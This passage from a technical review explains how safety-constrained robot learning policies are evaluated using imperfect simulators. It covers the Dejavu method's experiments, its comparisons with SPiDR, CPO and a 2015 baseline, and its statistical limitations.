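A designer who can accept some risk can let simulation replace part of the real testing. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run the candidate policy in many simulated scenes and in a few real ones, each paired with a simulated copy. If the policy succeeds in 90% of the simulated scenes but does 8 percentage points worse in the real scenes than in their copies, the corrected estimate of its real success rate is 82%. As with Dejavu, a poor simulator makes the estimate less precise but doesn't invalidate it. For robot arms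 handling objects, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%, though in one case the simulator was too inaccurate to save any.

Running the candidate policy avoids importance weights, but the test still takes many episodes. According to *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), 100 episodes are too few for a tight bound on average cost, however low the observed costs are, because the bound must allow for the highest possible cost. If even one bad run is unacceptable, only the tests on logs can be used.

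### Experiments in three pairs of simulators

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, using a second simulator as the "production" environment. They deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic.

| Task | What has a cost | Cost limit | What changed in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Stronger motors, less mass and damping |
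| PointGoal | Entering any of 16 hazards | 8 | Stronger motors, altered mass, less damping, delayed actions |
| IcyLake, a 4×4 grid | Stepping on an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% |

The limits apply to discounted cost, so they aren't comparable with the usual benchmark limit of 25. Each method ran with 20 seeds and started from the same safe policy. Dejavu, the 2015 method and the trust-region method CPO could use about 10 million production steps on the two robot tasks and 1 million on IcyLake. SPiDR, which penalises disagreement between simulators, trained without production data and deployed every policy without testing it.

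Dejavu kept its safety guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. SPiDR also stayed safe but earned less. The 2015 method was safe but hardly improved on its starting policy. CPO, which learned directly in production, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit.

Dejavu's advantage over the 2015 method comes from more training as well as a better test. Dejavu trained each candidate for 4.1 million simulated steps, while the 2015 method took one cautious step based on 64 real episodes. The 2015 method also allowed an error of 0.075 in each of about 30 rounds, so its formal guarantee over the whole run was worthless, although its policies stayed safe. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) reports similar caution in film recommendations.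 Policies trained to pass a high-confidence test almost always met the safety requirement but recommended hardly any new films.

The comparison with SPiDR is also uneven. SPiDR used no production data during its runs, not counting the risky trials used to tune its penalty to each production environment. Dejavu needed no such tuning, but it used most of its production budget. On PointGoal it used 8.65 million steps on average, or about 19 hours of robot time at CRAX's step length.

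One of Dejavu's assumptions did not fully hold. Importance weights average exactly 1 without a cap, but with the cap they averaged 0.98 on IcyLake, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity, so the test ignored some of the candidates' possible cost. If the average were 0.80 at every step, the test could miss a discounted cost of up to 20, four times the limit. The actual error was probably much smaller, because most steps have no cost and the weights start close to 1. Separate test episodes also measured the deployed policies' costs directly, and on HalfCheetahVelocity the evidence for safety comes more from these measurements than from the guarantee. Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm a failure rate below 10%, because even 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a rate of 14%.

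The most important limitation is that the production environments were simulators too. The mathematics applies to any environment that meets the assumptions, but a simulator can meet some of them by design. In these experiments, the physics stayed the same throughout each run, and every episode began with a reset. A warehouse robot goes straight from one job to the next, so a bad position or a low battery carries over, and its episodes aren't independent. Its motors also wear, and the floors change. Thomas and colleagues warned in 2015 that their guarantees become approximate when the environment changes, and noted that advertisers often retrain their policies daily for this reason. If a floor becomes slippery after the baseline has recorded its log, the log contains only dry-floor data, and Dejavu could approve a candidate that is safe only on a dry floor. Tangri and Calliess leave changing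 environments and operation without resets to future work.
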